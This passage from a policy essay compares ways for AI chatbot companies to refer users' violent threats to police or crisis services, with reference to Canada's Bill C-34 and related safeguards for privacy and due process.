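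Diab replies that AI companies have much less information. A clinician assessing a threat considers the person's history and access to weapons as well as what they say, and even clinicians find it difficult. A chatbot company usually has only the user's words, from people who may be writing crime novels, playing games or venting. If the law penalized companies for not reporting, Diab expects they would send police large numbers of ambiguous cases, and users would stop discussing painful subjects with chatbots. He notes that in Tumbler Ridge the police already knew about the shooter's mental-health crises and the guns.

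His point about context is right, but it also counts against the voluntary standards he prefers. A company that reports by choice has the same limited information as one that reports by law. It will report fewer harmless users to police, but it will also fail to report some dangerous ones whose police files would have made their conversations alarming. The disagreement is about whether a company that cannot tell if a user is dangerous should risk reporting a harmless person, as a legal duty encourages, or missing a dangerous one, as discretion allows.

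A duty to report threats would be fairer to companies, and easier to enforce, if it covered only those that a human reviewer had read and found credible. It would then apply when managers overruled their staff, but wouldn't punish a company for failing to recognize every threat. A company might still avoid the duty by having fewer people read flagged conversations, just as a company that never scans for child abuse images rarely has any to report.

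A duty also raises a constitutional question that voluntary referrals mostly avoid. Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people from unreasonable searches by the state. According to the Department of Justice Canada's Charter Statement, *Bill C-34* (2026), a law authorising a search must balance privacy against the state's interest and intrude "no more than reasonably necessary". Hannaford cites a 1990 Supreme Court case, *R. v. Duarte*, for the principle that the state cannot use intermediaries to get information it could not lawfully obtain itself.

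The more the state directs a company to read and report conversations, the easier it is to argue that the company is searching on the state's behalf. American courts have treated the nonprofit behind the CyberTipline as an arm of government for similar reasons. Bill C-34 falls somewhere in between, because the company would still decide, but under official guidance. The minister tabled the bill's Charter Statement on 19 October, more than four months after the bill itself. Geist (2026), in *Making the Case Against Its Own Bill*, found that most of the statement repeated the one for an earlier bill and that the new analysis concerned the age limit.

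The European Union already imposes such a duty on hosting services, a category that may or may not include chatbots. Van Dort found no such duty in the United States, though laws on reporting AI incidents can be mistaken for one. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. Those reports concern failures of the company's technology, so a developer would not normally have to file one about a user who plans a shooting with a chatbot that works as intended.

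### An independent body that sorts the reports

Some commentators want companies to report to a public body staffed by trained threat assessors, which would decide what to send to police. Diab mentions Canada's financial-intelligence agency, FINTRAC, as a precedent. He also mentions the EU's digital services coordinators, but they are a much weaker precedent because they supervise companies' compliance and do not sort reports about individuals. No country is known to have set up such a body for threats made to chatbots.

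The proposal's supporters have sometimes called this body a "digital safety commission", which is confusing because Bill C-34 would create a commission with nearly the same name and a different role. The bill's commission would write the guidelines on contacting police, but companies would notify the RCMP directly.

Diab accepts that a triage body could reduce over-reporting and make somebody clearly accountable. He objects that it would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations, and that its staff would still be reading fragments without knowing the person's circumstances. He is right about the scanning, but every design here depends on it, including the voluntary one, and OpenAI already does it.

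Whether the staff would lack context, as Diab describes, depends on whether the law let them search police records. If it did, they would have more information than the companies do. In the worked example, software flagged 10,050 people, and a check of police records reduced them to 220. A triage body could do that check, so that the police received only the 220 names instead of all 10,050.

That arrangement has two serious drawbacks. The body's staff could look up the police histories of thousands of people whom no officer suspects of anything, so the loss of privacy would only move to another office. Also, 30 of the 50 attackers in the example have no police record, so staff who relied on the search would hold back the warnings about them. Staff would need time to examine such cases in other ways, perhaps by asking the company for more of the conversation.

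When a user names a target and a day, going through a triage body would only delay the warning, so companies would still need a direct line to police for emergencies. The triage body would be most useful for vaguer cases, in which someone writes about violence for months without giving a date. But in those cases it might also pass the file on and consider its work finished, as agencies did with the boy who later attacked the dance class in Southport. The law would have to make somebody responsible for each case until police or another service had accepted it.

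### Crisis counsellors or police

The New York University Center on Tech Policy has proposed separating what a company does about a troubling conversation from what it reports to the government. Its report is named after two American phone numbers, 988 for mental-health crises and 911 for emergencies. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* summarises the framework. A company would refer a case to the authorities only if a human had reviewed it and it involved a credible, specific and imminent threat of serious violence. The company would have discretion over content that was worrying but not clearly illegal. For cases linked to a personal crisis, 988 might be a way to get the user support.

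Companies would have to maintain and disclose a policy on escalating violence and follow it in good faith, but they would have no general duty to monitor users. This proposal goes further than Geist's in one useful way, because the law would hold a company accountable for ignoring its own published rules. A good-faith test also gives companies less reason to over-report than a fine for each missed attacker would. But a company could pass the test by faithfully following a narrow policy.

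The NYU framework's trigger for a referral is already narrow. OpenAI's April criteria are more flexible, so the company may refer some people whose threats are not specific enough for the framework. The framework would probably have left the Tumbler Ridge account to OpenAI's discretion, since the company saw no imminent planning in it. The framework would therefore do more to keep harmless people out of police files than to get cases like that one reported.

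A crisis line is a better first response than a police visit for most suicidal people. Counsellors are trained to talk with them, and the call does not give the person a police record. However, a crisis line can help only if the user contacts it. Showing a phone number does not connect the user to anyone, so the Canadian bill's demand for a service with a human available at that moment is stronger than a standard message with a number. Counsellors can ask about weapons, but they can't see whether police once took guns from the caller's home.

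The split is hardest to apply when someone threatens both themselves and others, as the Brazilian farmer allegedly did. Sending him only to a counsellor would have left his son unprotected, so a credible threat to another person has to take priority. Counsellors may call emergency services if they believe a life is in immediate danger, so a person sent to 988 can still meet the police.

Parts of this design are already in use in OpenAI's policy on self-harm cases and New York's law on companion chatbots. The full framework, with separate routes and an enforceable policy on violence, is only a proposal.

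### How the designs compare on safeguards

Any of the other three designs can also split cases between crisis support and police. The split protects the people it keeps away from the police, but anyone whose case goes to officers still needs the same safeguards as everyone else. The table compares how easily the other three designs could provide six of these safeguards.

| Safeguard | Company discretion | Legal duty | Triage body |
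|---|---|---|---|
| Search without storage | Police must adopt the rule themselves | The law can require it, but police may want a record of what they received | Easiest, because the body can search, decide and delete |
| Deletion dates | Need a separate rule for police | The same law can set them | The same law can set them |
| Labels for unverified reports | Companies can add them but cannot make police keep them | The law can require them | The body can add its own assessment |
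| Outcome feedback to companies | Depends on police cooperation | The law can require it | The body can collect results for all companies |
| Notice and correction | The company can give notice but cannot correct a police file | The law can require both | The body can also hear complaints |
| Audits by group | Company and police each hold part of the data | Company and police each hold part of the data | The body could see both parts |

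The triage body looks like the best option in theory, partly because it hasn't been tried. A triage body and a legal duty to report would both need legislation, and legislators could write safeguards into it. Leaving reports to companies' discretion needs no new law, so police can apply their ordinary rules and keep whatever a company sends.

Searching without storing is the least tested of the six proposals. Police would check their records once and, if they found no reason to act, keep only the date of the referral and a case number. But a second referral would then look like a first one. As a compromise, police could seal the referral for a year and open it only if another arrived. A fixed deletion date would then matter more than the seal, because officers can always find a reason to keep a file longer.

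Canada's law on bank reports already uses deletion dates, and the American rules for criminal-intelligence files use labels. A useful label for an AI company's referral would show which company sent it, whether a person had read the whole conversation, whether the chatbot's replies were included, and what police had confirmed themselves. Under Bill C-34, the Commission could recommend that companies supply most of this information. But section 17 concerns what companies send, so it would not stop the RCMP from filing the warning without its label or keeping it indefinitely.

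The fusion center in northern California already gives social media companies some feedback, such as whether police made an arrest. The safety plans in the Canadian bill would include the number of notifications but not their outcomes. Section 58 allows regulations to add other information, so the government could ask for outcomes later. However, companies can report only the outcomes that police share with them.

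The bill's clearest gap is the lack of notice to users whose chatbot conversations a company sends to the police. If a social media company blocks a post as child abuse material or an intimate image shared without consent, the bill gives the person who posted it notice, a chance to respond and a right to ask for reconsideration. The chatbot sections give users none of these rights. Immediate notice could warn a dangerous person or provoke an attack, so the law would have to allow a delay. It could require police to notify the user once they close the case, unless a judge agreed to postpone the notice. The user could then explain, for example, that the conversation was a draft of a novel, and ask the police to delete or correct the entry.

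OpenMedia, which campaigns for an open internet, has asked for a different safeguard. In testimony on 17 November, its executive director, Matt Hatfield, urged MPs to make companies assess how their safety measures affect users' privacy and expression, and whether those effects are proportionate. Schuler reports in *OpenMedia to CHPC* that the Commission would have to do the same in writing whenever it published guidance. This would be particularly useful for the guidelines on contacting police, because the Commission would have to explain why it chose a threshold and say how many harmless people it expected companies to report.

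Outside watchdogs audited police lists in Chicago and London for unequal treatment only after the lists had been running for years. Bill C-34 requires the Commission to take equality rights into account when it writes guidelines. It also makes discrimination a factor in judging whether a social media company's measures against harmful content are adequate. The chatbot sections omit that factor, as well as the clause under which social media companies need not restrict expression unreasonably. A company could therefore meet its chatbot duties using software that wrongly flagged messages in one dialect twice as often as those in another, without having to check for the difference.
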